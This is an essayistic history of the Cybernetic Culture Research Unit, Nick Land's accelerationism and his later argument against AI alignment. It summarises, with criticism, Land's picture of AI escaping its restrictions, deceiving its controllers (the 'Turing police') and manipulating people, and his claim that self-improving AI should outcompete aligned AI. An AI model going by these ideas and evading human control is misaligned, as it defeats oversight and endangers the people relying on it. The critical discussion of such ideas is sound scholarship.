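# The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit and the Roots of Accelerationism

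## The unit at Warwick and in Leamington Spa, 1995 to about 2003

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) was a collective of staff, students and outside writers that formed at the University of Warwick, in the English Midlands, in 1995. Sadie Plant, a cultural theorist who wrote about women and digital technology, led it first, followed by Nick Land, a philosophy lecturer. The group left the university in 1998, worked from nearby Leamington Spa and then London, and had faded out by about 2003. It produced a pamphlet journal, some conferences and performances, a little music, and a body of theory-fiction, writing that presents philosophical claims as fiction without marking where the philosophy ends and the fiction begins.

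Although the CCRU did no technical work on AI, its ideas bear on arguments about AI. Its members described capitalism and machine intelligence as one self-reinforcing process that nobody steers, and Land later drew on that picture to argue against AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. According to a seminar abstract from the Australian National University, writers often cite Land's work of the 1990s as a major source of accelerationism, a family of views holding that people should speed up the processes driven by capitalism and technology, or that they cannot stop them. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), the pro-AI movement that began online in 2022, shares the name.

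### Feedback and deterritorialisation

Cybernetics is the study of how systems regulate or change themselves through feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room and off once the room is warm. Positive feedback reinforces a change, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound is amplified again and again until it becomes a howl. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the field in the 1940s, valued negative feedback for its stabilising effect and regarded runaway positive feedback as a danger. Plant and Land reversed this judgement in a joint essay, "Cyberpositive". According to *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 1999), they first presented it in 1992. The music journalist Simon Reynolds wrote that feature for the magazine *Lingua Franca*, which never ran it. It is the fullest history of the unit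 from its own time, and it quotes both the members and the university.

The other half of the unit's vocabulary came from two French writers, the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Deterritorialisation is their word for a process breaking loose from the order that held it in place. They argue that capitalism constantly causes this and then partly reverses it. Mackay and Brassier (2011) explain in their *Editors' Introduction* to Land's collected writings that, in his use of the idea, trade and migration dissolve the old ties of tribe and inheritance, while the family and the nation-state bind people again.

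In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further in the market's own direction. They leaned towards going further, borrowing Nietzsche's phrase "accelerate the process". Plant suggested to Reynolds that if capitalism sweeps the past away, as Marx thought, perhaps it should do so faster. Reynolds traced the advice to Deleuze and Guattari's later book, *A Thousand Plateaus*, but the passage is in *Anti-Oedipus*, where the CCRU member Mark Fisher also placed it.

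Robin Mackay, a Warwick student in those years who now writes as Maya B. Kronic, told Haworth in *Towards a Transcendental Deduction of Jungle* that the unit's name had two meanings. "Cybernetic culture" meant both a culture increasingly shaped by computers and culture as itself a cybernetic system, in which images, sounds and ideas spread, break apart and recombine through feedback.

### From Birmingham to Warwick

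Warwick had Britain's largest graduate school in philosophy outside Oxford and was known for recent French and German thought. Land was its great attraction for a certain kind of student. He drank with undergraduates, asked what they were working on, and had no patience with the idea that philosophy should centre on human beings. In Prospect's *Nick Land* (2017), a former doctoral student remembered an older professor asking Land how an argument about plague rats might fit within human experience. Land answered that human experience deserved about as much study as that of sea slugs.

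Plant was teaching cultural studies at Birmingham, in the department where Stuart Hall and others had analysed youth subcultures in the 1970s. She was close to giving up on universities when Warwick offered her a research fellowship and the prospect of her own centre. She brought many of her students with her. Several already performed together as Switch, a group that included Fisher, Steve Metcalf and Angus Carlyle. They gave conference papers in front of looped clips from *Terminator* and *Predator*.

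Accounts differ on when this happened. Mackay thought that Plant arrived in 1996, but warned that these memories were not authoritative. In June 1995, *Cyber seers* (Durham, 1995), an article in a higher-education newspaper, reported that Plant was still a lecturer at Birmingham and would join Warwick that autumn. This settles the matter and fits the date the unit gave Reynolds, October 1995. Dates before 1995, which also circulate, must refer to the friendships and reading from which the unit grew. Plant and Land had been a couple for some years and had been writing together since at least 1992.

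The first year was hectic. Members ran reading groups, lectures and research sessions, and in February 1996 held a seminar called Afro-Futures with the music critic Kodwo Eshun. For a conference on situationism at the Hacienda, a Manchester nightclub, they wrote a collective text named "Swarmachines" by cutting up everyone's drafts and taping the pieces together on the floor of Fisher's flat. Mackay laid a jungle soundtrack under the recorded voices. (Jungle was a fast British dance music built from chopped-up drum breaks and heavy bass, and the group took it as a model for how to write.)

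Later summaries tend to conflate two journals from this milieu. Monoskop's *Cybernetic Culture Research Unit*, a reference page, credits the group with *Collapse*. But Mackay told Haworth that he and a fellow student, Robert O'Toole, had started the original *\*\*\*collapse* as a fanzine before Plant and Switch arrived. The unit's own journal was *Abstract Culture*, which came out in "swarms", bundles of five separate pamphlets, from the winter of 1997 onwards.

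### Who ran Virtual Futures

The best-known events associated with the CCRU are the Virtual Futures conferences at Warwick, which Urbanomic, the press that Mackay later founded, lists among the unit's activities. But the first two, in 1994 and 1995, took place before the unit existed. Three postgraduates, Eric Cassidy, Dan O'Hara and Otto Imken, organised them. Durham counted 540 people at the second, nearly twice the attendance of the first. They had come for talks on Deleuze and Guattari, and for the performance artist Stelarc, who let a muscle stimulator jerk his left arm with 50-volt shocks.

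It is less clear who organised the conference of May 1996, subtitled Datableed. Reynolds wrote that the CCRU organised all of it, and Ccru's *Resume*, a dated list that the unit put online, includes it among "events organized". Mackay, who helped to run it, remembered a split between two camps. One wanted to discuss complex systems and biotechnology in a strict technical sense. The other, which formed around the CCRU and had Fisher as its loudest voice, wanted to turn the conference into a performance. Most of the original organisers left, and Mackay and a couple of others took over the work while the unit pushed the programme in the direction it wanted. Mackay also made music for the CCRU's pieces, so the disagreement is partly about who counted as a member, but Reynolds's claim that the unit organised the whole conference still seems too strong.

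In 1996 the audience heard DJ sets, speakers such as the theorist Manuel DeLanda and the novelist Pat Cadigan, and four or five papers spoken over music made for the purpose. Some people who had come every year wanted to know why nobody was talking about cyberspace. The financial accounts were also in disorder, and Mackay thought this had got the philosophy department into trouble and ended the series.

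### How the university could deny that the unit existed

Plant resigned in March 1997, less than two years after she arrived. The university decided to wind the unit down, and Land directed it for a last year. In a 1999 online history, the collective, writing as Ccru, quoted an official statement that the unit "does not, has not and will never exist". The members had given Reynolds nearly the same words in an email. Both versions come from the unit, and neither names the official or document it quotes.

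Andrew Benjamin, the philosophy department's director of graduate studies, gave Reynolds a more mundane explanation. A proposal for a research centre at Warwick had to pass through a series of committees, with an external committee overseeing standards, before the university recognised the centre. Plant's students would then have registered with the CCRU instead of with philosophy. Plant left before the paperwork was finished, so officially, Benjamin said, one would have to say that the CCRU had never existed. He admitted that there was an office with CCRU on the door about fifty metres from his own, that students held seminars in it, and that informally the unit was thriving. CCRU's *Abstract Culture* (2024), a reprint of the journal, gives the unit's postal address as the Social Studies Faculty, although its office was in philosophy.

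The members believed the department had got rid of them. They compared themselves to Kurtz, the officer in *Apocalypse Now* whose methods the army disowns, and said that their interdisciplinary work had embarrassed the philosophers into closing the unit. There was certainly friction. Benjamin called "cyber-theory" a meaningless term. One member of the department objected to Suzanne Livingston's doctoral research by asking what neurology had to do with capitalism, and Fisher had to defend his thesis at meeting after meeting. Plant raised the problem of finding external examiners for such work. Mackay had the impression that she felt unwelcome and saw no reason to stay.

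These accounts conflict less than the two sides supposed. Missing paperwork explains the unit's formal status, and the hostility helps explain why nobody at Warwick hurried to complete it after Plant left. There is little evidence that the university expelled the unit. The room stayed open for about a year after Plant's departure, Land kept his post, and the students continued their doctorates. Even Fisher, who was angrier than most, told Reynolds that the department's strategy was "to wait for it to die". Later retellings are more dramatic. The MSCP course description *Invaders from the Future* describes the unit as "banished from academia", and an essay published by Urbanomic says Warwick ejected it in 1997.

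### Virotechnics and Land's resignation

Under Land, the unit first tried to recruit postgraduates in mathematics and the sciences, with little success. In October 1997 it held its next conference, Virotechnics, at a media centre in Wolverhampton, 35 miles from the campus. The department had scheduled a seminar at the same time for Land to explain where the CCRU's research was going. According to Steve Goodman, another member, Land had to cancel the seminar to attend the conference, which in effect meant giving up his job.

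Land also faced a slower pressure from the periodic assessment of British departments' publications. Warwick did not count what he and his students were writing as philosophy, so his work earned the department nothing. This left him in a weak position, and he felt obliged to resign with effect from the end of the academic year. Mackay and Brassier also date his resignation to 1998. They add that he had no academic ambition and willingly accepted the consequences of his provocations.

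### Leamington Spa and the turn to numbers

Reynolds visited the unit in a top-floor office above a branch of The Body Shop on Leamington's main street. He met three women and four men, mostly in their twenties, who gave him tea and sat him between three cassette players for a re-enactment of a piece from Virotechnics. They hoped to support themselves as an independent think-tank by selling pamphlets, CDs and books.

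Diagrams covered the walls. One combined the Tree of Life from Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, with the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. The members clearly thought the newest, a spiral crossed by a scale running from nine down to one, was enormously important. They had derived it using two old numerological operations. Digital reduction adds up the digits of a number until one digit is left, so 1998 gives 27 and then 9. Triangular numbering replaces a number with the sum of all whole numbers up to it, so 4 becomes 10. The group credited the spiral to "Professor Barker", a teacher they had made up, though Land was reluctant to call him imaginary. Land said they worked this way because diagrams and numbers were "crisper" and more rigorous than philosophical prose.

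Plant told Reynolds that she could not go along with the numerical mysticism, and disliked being cast as the sensible one. Mackay, who had tried to work on the same questions, described to Haworth a seminar that Land held in a campus bar at ten in the morning. Land handed round diagrams of a computer keyboard with lines joining the initials of the chapters of *A Thousand Plateaus*. When students told Land they were worried about him, he replied that there was no need, because "the entity" had something for him to do. Mackay found the episode alarming, but he also admired Land for no longer letting embarrassment limit his thinking.

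The unit presented its number system to the public in Syzygy, which ran from 26 February to 28 March 1999 at Beaconsfield, a gallery in south London. It made Syzygy with the art collective Orphan Drift, and the Arts Council of England funded it. The collective's archive page, *Syzygy*, describes an alternative calendar that responded to the coming millennium and the Y2K computer bug. Five invented figures, or avatars, each presided over a three-day weekend of performances and workshops. In the CCRU's number system, a syzygy is one of the five pairs of digits that add up to nine. The accompanying issue of *Abstract Culture* was titled *Digital Hyperstition*, after the unit's word for a fiction that helps to make itself real.

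### When it ended

Mackay, by then an outsider with an ordinary job, went to Syzygy and thought the material didn't suit a white gallery. The group was falling apart at about that time, and the show may have made it worse. Land, who had used amphetamines heavily, had a breakdown and dropped out of public view in the early 2000s, which left the group without the person who had held it together since 1997. The ANU abstract dates his departure from Warwick and move to China to 1998, but this omits the years in Leamington and London. Prospect dates his disappearance and subsequent arrival in Shanghai to around the turn of the century.

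In *They Can Be Different in the Future Too* (Wilson, 2017), an interview recorded in 2010, Fisher said that the unit "was never formally disbanded" and had never been formally constituted either. The unit's own list continues past Syzygy with a column in the magazine *Mute* from April 2000 and appearances in Graz, Rotterdam and London, and ends with a presentation in Toronto in October 2001. The usual closing date of 2003 comes largely from the title of the collected texts, *Writings 1997–2003*, and is a better guide to when the writing stopped than to when the group did. By 2003 Fisher was teaching philosophy at a further education college in Kent and had started a blog.

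Membership was always loose, but Mackay named seven core members from the Warwick period: Plant, Land, Fisher, Goodman, Livingston, Anna Greenspan and Luciana Parisi. Plant became a freelance author, and Land returned as a political writer on the far right. Fisher, who died in 2017, became a critic of music and politics and was widely read on the left. Goodman founded the record label Hyperdub as Kode9 and wrote a book on sound as a weapon. Greenspan and Parisi became academics studying digital media. Among the associates, Eshun wrote on black electronic music and science fiction, and the philosophers Iain Hamilton Grant and Ray Brassier helped start the speculative realism movement.

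## What the texts say about feedback, capital and machine intelligence

Most of the essays that made the CCRU known predate the group, but later writers often credit them to it, as an essay published by Urbanomic does. The dates and author names below come from the source list in *Fanged Noumena*, a 2011 collection of Land's essays, and from Sequence Press's contents list for a later accelerationist anthology.

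| Text | Signed by | First presented or printed |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyberpositive" | Plant and Land | presented 1992, printed 1994 |
| "Circuitries" | Land | 1992 |
| "Machinic Desire" | Land | 1993 |
| "Meltdown" | Land | presented 1994, printed 1997 |
| *Zeros + Ones* | Plant | 1997 |
| "Swarmachines" | CCRU | 1997 |
| "Communiqué One" | Ccru | 1998 |

The unit is partly responsible for the confusion over who wrote what. In "Communiqué One", a message to Reynolds, Ccru rejected any "biographical attribution" and made "absolute impersonality" part of its definition of cybernetic culture. Who signed each text still matters, because Land, Plant and the collective held different views of capital.

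### Capital as a machine intelligence

*Cyberpositive* (Plant and Land, 1994) begins, "Catastrophe is the past coming apart. Anastrophe is the future coming together." On this view, what looks like breakdown to people living through it is something new assembling itself. In the full essay, which *Κυβερνοθετική* (Plant and Land, 2021) gives in Greek translation, they trace Wiener's preference for negative feedback to his work on guiding weapons. They argue that he wanted cybernetics to be a tool of human mastery and a defence against anything alien. Their own model of positive feedback is addiction, in which consuming more makes people want more. They say that Coca-Cola, which once contained cocaine, taught the rest of capitalism how to sell.

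The larger feedback loop runs between markets and technology. A firm that buys better machines undercuts its rivals, so the rivals must buy better machines too. Their orders pay for the next generation of machines, which opens new markets. Plant and Land thought that markets and technology had begun to accelerate each other in a runaway process.

Governments try to hold the process back, but they use the same technology to do it. Plant and Land claim that each improvement in security opens new routes of invasion faster than it closes old ones. They compare the war on drugs to an autoimmune disease because capitalism is attacking one of its own markets. Some of their evidence is bad, such as their claim that vaccination weakens the immune system, when vaccination trains it. The drug trade is better evidence, but it shows at most that one kind of ban fails.

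Land called markets the "immanent intelligence" of production in "Machinic Desire". As the economist Friedrich Hayek had argued in 1945, a price condenses what many buyers and sellers know, and producers adjust to it without anyone directing them. Land added that the system reinvests its earnings in improving this process, automating first labour and then calculation. He said that abolishing markets to rescue the economy from capital would be like removing a worker's cerebral cortex to cure false beliefs.

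From there Land concluded that capital is already a form of machine intelligence, and that people are its temporary material. "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag," he wrote in "Meltdown". He took his biological precedent from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals, and that DNA began as a component of them and later replaced them. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the idea, arguing that machines now depend on human beings as DNA once depended on clay, and may discard them in the same way.

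The clay hypothesis is speculative, and even if it is right, it shows only that such a takeover can happen. DNA could replace the crystals because it came to copy itself without them. Land conceded in "CyberGothic", an essay published in 1998, that even very complex technical systems "still lack an autonomous reproductive system" and so are parasites on human society. The argument also depends on what "intelligence" means. Most economists would agree that markets are intelligent if that means they solve problems no single person could solve. But Land needs an intelligence that could continue without the people whose wants now drive prices, and the argument from prices doesn't show that one exists.

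Land was more perceptive about AI research itself. In "Meltdown" he contrasted expert systems, which follow rules that programmers write in advance, with connectionist AI, which uses networks that learn. He expected connectionist AI to be explosive and hard to predict. Learning networks did become the dominant approach, but they came out of laboratories with large budgets and deliberate plans. In "Machinic Desire" Land had played down the laboratory as the place where AI would arrive.

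### Does the loop run away?

A positive feedback loop does not necessarily grow without limit. Suppose a quantity changes by 100 and each pass round the loop adds a further change equal to *g* times the previous one. The total change is 100 + 100*g* + 100*g*² + …, which equals 100/(1 − *g*) when *g* is between −1 and 1.

- With *g* = −0.5 the feedback is negative. The changes go 100, −50, 25, −12.5, and the total settles at about 67.
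- With *g* = 0.5 the feedback is positive, and the total still settles, at 200.
- With *g* = 1.1 it never settles. The first ten terms add up to about 1,600 and the first fifty to about 116,000, and growth continues until money, energy, customers or something else runs out.

An economy can therefore be full of positive feedback and remain stable. Land would have to show that *g* stays at 1 or above for the whole loop between markets and technology, and he offers no estimate. Some of the loops also involve negative feedback. When a good is scarce, its price rises, so buyers buy less and producers make more. The information processing that impressed Land in prices works through this feedback. In "Meltdown" he appealed to the economics of increasing returns, in which success leads to more success. Each new user of a program, for example, makes it more useful to the others, but the program's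 growth slows once nearly everybody has it.

Land saw part of this difficulty early. In "Circuitries" he distinguished circuits that stabilise, circuits that run away briefly and burn out, and circuits that run away over the long range. He accused Wiener's followers of treating all runaway as the brief kind. A long-range circuit redesigns itself as it grows, so a limit that would have stopped one version does not stop the next. In terms of the sum, the system repeatedly lifts *g* back above 1. This is the best part of the theory, and economic history gives it some support. Britain, for example, turned to coal when it ran short of wood, though such cases do not prove that every later limit will give way.

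Land's "Meltdown" lists thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, then says "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The gaps are 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. Each is half the one before, so the same formula gives their sum as 256/(1 − 0.5) = 512 years, and an infinite series of thresholds would end in 2012. Once Land had chosen the starting year and the first gap, repeated halving determined all the other dates, regardless of what happened in those years. A colleague told Reynolds that in the early 1990s Land also prophesied the next crash in world markets from the timing of earlier ones, which "smacked of an infatuation with the power of numbers". Land described his thresholds as following a "logistic curve", which is odd, because a logistic curve normally represents growth that levels off.

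### An invasion from the future

In "Machinic Desire", Land wrote that what people see as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial ...". This space has to build itself entirely from its enemy's resources, that is, from human wants, firms and institutions.

Taken literally, this means that a later state of the world helps to cause earlier ones. Land often wrote as if he meant it literally. He described drives as steered by circuits that pass through future outcomes, and he insisted in "Meltdown" that contact with the future was a matter of "communications engineering" and had nothing to do with hope or prophecy. He supported this with Deleuze's idea of the virtual, which is real without being actual. On this account, the future is already at work as what "CyberGothic" calls "the abstract motor of the actual". But saying that the future is real in some sense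 does not show that it has effects now, and Land described no event that needs a future cause to explain it.

A more modest reading drops the backward causation but keeps most of what is interesting. Investors pay today for profits they expect in ten years, and their money builds the factory that may earn those profits. The cause is their present expectation, not the future factory. Hindsight can also make an outcome look like a cause. A marble dropped into a bowl ends at the bottom from almost any starting point, and someone who knew only where it ended might say that the bottom had drawn it in. Similarly, if competition keeps selecting whatever automates best, the history of capitalism will look in retrospect like the assembly of a machine. This is the reading that the evidence can support, though Land would have rejected it as too tame.

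### The human security system and the Turing police

Land called everything that resists the process the "human security system". The term covers not only the regulation of machines but also the state, the family and the individual self, all of which he pictured as fortified cities that let the outside in only on their own terms. "Machinic Desire" opens with a scene from the film *Blade Runner*, in which a company tests an employee to find out whether he is a replicant, an artificial human. The replicant shoots the examiner when asked about his mother, and Land sides with the replicant.

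When writing about AI, Land borrowed the Turing police from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). This agency, named after Alan Turing, stops artificial minds from growing beyond their permitted limits. One of those minds, Wintermute, manipulates a group of people into breaking its restrictions so that it can merge with its twin. In "Meltdown" AI arrives as property, bound by rules stored in memory it cannot rewrite, which Land called "Asimov-ROM" after Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. The Turing police are waiting for it, so it "has to be cunning from the start". They plan for its escape as they would for a nuclear accident, in which they lose control and the software copies itself. Land conceded that there was "reason enough for anxiety".

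In these texts, controlling an AI is like policing a prisoner, and it teaches the AI to hide. This assumes the AI already has a goal that the police forbid. Gibson gave Wintermute such a goal in *Neuromancer* because his plot required one. Land took this assumption from the novel, and only much later argued about what goals an AI would have.

### Plant and the collective

Plant shared Land's distrust of central control, but she cared more about who would be freed from it. In *Zeros + Ones* she wrote about Ada Lovelace, who described Charles Babbage's planned computer in the 1840s, and then about weavers, typists and telephone operators. She argued that men had treated both women and machines as instruments, and that both were escaping men's control as the machines grew more complex and connected. Reynolds's report, copied on Fisher's blog k-punk as *Simon’s interview with CCRU* (1998), describes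 the book as a weave of sampled writings credited in footnotes.

At first, the difference from Land was one of emphasis. Mackay and Brassier point out that his earliest essays also gave women the leading part in breaking up patriarchy and the nation-state. By "Meltdown", hardly any humans are left to benefit. Nicholas Blincoe, who took his doctorate at Warwick in 1993, remembered the CCRU as feminist and queer, with many ideas of what desire might become, and contrasted this with the "let's head to death" of Land's own papers. Peter Heft quotes Blincoe in the introduction to the reprint of the CCRU's journal, and the pamphlets support Blincoe's account.

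"Swarmachines" also supports his view, in a different way. The collective reused Land's first six dates and gave each a name, from Leviathan in 1500 to Babylon in 1996, but they divided capital in two. One side consisted of pyramids of command, in which AI, capital, media and the military fuse and a "logic-slaved AI" follows orders. The other was what they called the jungle, made up of street markets, pirate networks and dance music made on samplers. The danger they saw was a nostalgic European fascism. Here AI serves the controllers, almost the reverse of its role in "Meltdown", and escape comes through sound and crowds. The collective still shared Land's contempt for political programmes and promised "no plans for an alternative state".

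### Hyperstition, Professor Barker and the numogram

By the end of the decade the unit had turned the idea of a future that brings itself about into a theory of fiction centred on "hyperstition", which Martel (2021), in a Chicago dissertation, explains as a blend of "hyper" and "superstition". On its website, the unit defined a hyperstition as an element of culture that makes itself real, a fiction that works as a time-travelling device, a "coincidence intensifier", and a "call to the Old Ones". The Orphan Drift Archive credits this four-part definition, in slightly different wording, to Land in a 1995 publication.

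A bank run shows how much of this is ordinary. Suppose a sound bank holds 100 million pounds in deposits, keeps 10 million in cash and has lent out the rest. A false rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Once depositors ask for more than 10 million, the bank must sell its loans quickly and at a loss, and it may then actually fail because of the rumour. The imagined failure works like a message from the future, although it acts only through people's fear in the present. Coincidences intensify that fear, because a closed branch or a slow payment that nobody would have noticed a week earlier now looks like proof.

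The Old Ones, ancient beings waiting to return in Lovecraft's stories, play no part in the example. They stand for the unit's sense that something inhuman gains from the process. Without them, hyperstition is close to the self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton coined in 1948 and explained with a bank run.

It also has the same limit, which is that it works only on things that respond to what people believe about them. Banks and holy cities do, but a bridge with a faulty girder doesn't. *Hyperstition* (Carstens, 2013) reproduces an interview that attributes the effect to the "sensitivity of the object to its postulation". The interview's example is Jerusalem, where people invested because they believed the city had a special destiny, until it did have one. In the CCRU's story "Lemurian Time War", a character named Kaye goes further and holds that reality is "composed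 of fictions", a line quoted in the LessWrong post *lemurian time war by ccru*. Kaye uses "fictions" to mean the systems of signs that shape how people perceive, feel and act, which describes money fairly well but girders poorly.

The unit put the method into practice with Professor Barker, a teacher its members invented. They modelled him on Professor Challenger, an Arthur Conan Doyle hero whom Deleuze and Guattari had also borrowed. Through Barker they could state doctrines that no real person had to defend. His main doctrine, as they explained it to Reynolds, is that culture is another layer of the Earth and that the same traumatic patterns recur in metals, oceans, markets and drum breaks.

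The numogram, the unit's best-known diagram, links the five syzygies, the pairs of digits that add up to nine. Subtracting the smaller digit in a pair from the larger gives a digit in the next pair. The difference between 8 and 1 is 7, which leads to the pair 7 and 2. Their difference is 5, which leads to 5 and 4, and the difference between those is 1, which leads back to 8 and 1. The unit called this loop the time circuit. The pairs 6 and 3, and 9 and 0, lead only to themselves, and the members placed them outside ordinary time. The arithmetic is correct, but the pattern depends on counting in base ten. In base twelve, the same method gives a single loop of five pairs, with one pair left over.

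### Inevitability and metaphor

The cultural critic Judith Williamson accused the unit of inevitabilism, or presenting one future as already settled, and of misusing metaphor. The essays give grounds for both complaints, and also contain the beginnings of a reply.

Land dismissed complaints about his use of metaphor. In "Circuitries" he used schizophrenia as a name for capitalism's power to dissolve fixed identities, and listed among the "stupid questions" whether he was using the word properly and whether he felt guilty about playing with so much suffering. In "Machinic Desire" he drew his defence from *Anti-Oedipus*, saying that such terms are "not metaphors, but matter itself". This makes his position harder to defend, because a metaphor only has to be illuminating. If capital is literally a virus, someone should be able to say what it copies, how faithfully, and what would count as a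 cure, but Land does not explain any of these.

Land's position on inevitability is less clear. "Circuitries" concludes that anyone who thinks the process can be stopped is "even more stupid than we seem". Yet a year later, "Machinic Desire" urged revolutionaries to press for ever freer markets, which seems unnecessary if the process will happen anyway. "Meltdown" offers a partial answer, that the task is "not a matter of building the future, but of dismantling the past". On this view, people cannot choose the outcome but can remove obstacles to it. If so, they can also create obstacles, which gives them a choice over the pace at least.

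## Accelerationism is named and divides, and Land argues against alignment

Land had dropped out of view, but his former students went on arguing about him. In the late 2000s, Fisher's k-punk was one of a loose group of blogs whose writers wondered whether the left could use anything from the Warwick years. The British critic Benjamin Noys, an opponent, gave them their name in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), which described an "accelerationism" in French books of the 1970s, among them *Anti-Oedipus* and Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy*. His definition, quoted in *Escape Velocities* (Williams, 2013), attributes to the French writers the view that if capitalism generates the forces that dissolve it, radicals should push it further, "the worse the better".

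*Fanged Noumena* followed in 2011 and brought Land's essays to readers who had never seen the pamphlets. Noys's term "accelerationism" remained in use, and it appears among the research credited to him in REF 2021. Land's writing had earned Warwick nothing in a predecessor of that assessment.

Hardly anyone who took up the name held the view Noys had described. Land wanted more capitalism because he liked it, and did not expect it to collapse. Fisher had shared the CCRU's contempt for political programmes, but by *Capitalist Realism* (2009) he was calling for a new "collective subject", people able to act together against the system. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast*, a history of the term, quotes a 2013 essay in which Fisher denied that "everything produced 'under' capitalism fully belongs to capitalism". Automation, for example, could let people work less, but employers use it to make jobs insecure.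 Fisher wanted to speed up the first tendency against the second. He disagreed with Land about agency, because Land thought capital was the only agent that counted.

### The stagnation objection and Land's definition

Williams and Srnicek turned this into a programme in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS* (2013). They wanted a modernity that "neoliberalism is inherently unable to generate", and named climate breakdown as the most serious threat. In an essay of his own that year, Williams proposed taking over the existing machinery of finance, production and logistics for collective ends. His example was Cybersyn, a network of telex machines and a mainframe that Chile's socialist government used in the early 1970s to try to manage the country's economy.

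Williams argued against Land that capitalism had not accelerated. It had delivered "marginally improved consumer gadgetry" amid political inertia, and Thatcher and Reagan had deregulated markets while preaching Victorian family values. In Williams's view, Land had confused speed with acceleration, since society was moving fast within fixed limits. But the left had to distinguish its own version of progress from capitalist development, a difficulty that O'Sullivan (2014) pointed out in *The Missing Subject of Accelerationism*.

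In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land called the manifesto's distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial". He argued that anything that can consistently feed acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital", so a left-wing version could never gain serious momentum.

The Soviet Union's fast, state-commanded industrialisation in the 1930s shows what is wrong with Land's definition of capital. If it counts as capital, the word no longer has much to do with markets or private ownership, and a successful left-accelerationist government would count as capital too. Calling that government's success capital would not make it any less possible. If the Soviet case does not count because it did not last, Land has to specify in advance how long a system must last to count.

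The thesis is therefore unfalsifiable as a definition. Land plainly also believes a related claim that can be tested, that competing firms will always outpace planners. Some of the evidence since 2013 supports this claim, since large language models, which are much more than improved gadgets, came largely from competing private firms. But the claim could turn out false, and Land relied on the definition when he dismissed the left in advance.

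### Unconditional accelerationism

In 2017 Land endorsed a younger group who called themselves unconditional accelerationists because they attached neither left-wing nor right-wing conditions to the process. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) sets out their argument that markets and technology make society steadily more complex, that control depends on being able to observe and classify what one controls, and that collective steering of any kind must therefore eventually fail.

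The essay's best evidence is the homeostat, a machine the cybernetician Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. When disturbed, it tries new internal settings until it becomes stable. Four homeostats with 25 settings each, all wired to one another, have 25⁴ (about 390,000) combinations to search and could settle in a couple of seconds. A hundred have 25¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10¹⁴⁰), and the search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

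The arithmetic holds only if every unit affects every other. If the hundred units are split into 25 separate groups of four, each group settles in seconds. Companies and governments similarly divide work among departments that deal with one another through a few fixed channels. The homeostat example is a strong argument against trying to control everything in detail, but a much weaker one against a tax or a safety rule. A commenter on the essay also relayed an objection Brassier had made to Land, that if nobody steers the process deliberately, some hidden group may steer it for its own ends.

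### Neoreaction and race

By then Land had spent about five years writing for a different audience, the far-right blogging movement known as neoreaction. The movement took its lead from Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug and wanted chief executives to run states as companies. Land joined its pro-market wing. He had no interest in winning elections and preferred "exit", the freedom to leave one political system for a competing one.

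He also defended "human biodiversity", his circle's name for the claim, rejected by mainstream geneticists, that racial groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. Xenogothic calls him a proponent of scientific racism. Land despised white nationalists, who wanted to preserve a people, but he too believed in a hierarchy based on heredity. He expected capitalism to sort people by IQ until the old racial categories no longer mattered.

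The word took on another meaning in March 2019, when a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. His 87-page manifesto used "accelerationism" once, for the tactic of worsening conflict to bring on a race war. A widely read article in *Vox* linked the killings to Warwick. Xenogothic rejects equating the killer's views with Land's, because the killer wanted to save the white race and Land welcomes the dissolution of every existing human type, but it faults Land for never condemning the attack. The shared name is not evidence that Warwick's accelerationism influenced the killer. Sharing it with him did, however, end what remained of the left's claim to the word, and Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, finds that the right-wing versions are the ones that lasted.

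### From the economy to AI

Land's case against alignment grew out of an argument among neoreactionaries about economics. Michael Anissimov, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, argued that the economy should serve something beyond itself. Land replied in a 2013 post called "Monkey Business" that modernity reverses means and ends. He argued that people build tools and markets for their own purposes, and the growth of those tools and markets then becomes the purpose. The post's title refers to the other things people want.

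He made the same argument about artificial minds on his blog, Outside In, in posts later collected as *Xenosystems*. In the 1990s he had borrowed an AI from *Neuromancer* that already wanted to escape, but now he tried to explain why any advanced AI would have desires of its own.

Land argued against what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants as an end in itself. A brilliant AI could want to cure diseases or to turn the planet into paperclips. Bostrom did not predict which of these engineers would build. But if the thesis is right, nobody can count on an AI becoming decent just because it becomes clever. Somebody has to work on its goals, and this work is called alignment.

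Land replies that some drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with nearly any goal. He argues that these are the only real purposes, because nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a useful drive. In his view, an AI devoted to improving its own intelligence will beat any AI held to a goal set from outside. He concludes that alignment cannot last and that people who understand this should stop wanting it.

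### Drives and final values

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had listed drives that are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom accepted the list, which is plausible. Pollack illustrates the idea in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017) with the example of someone who wants to read *Hamlet* and must first learn to read. Similarly, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants healthy children will both gather energy and defend themselves, but they will use the energy for different purposes. Land wrote that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes", but this doesn't follow from Omohundro's list, because a drive that serves every goal can still be only a means to those goals.

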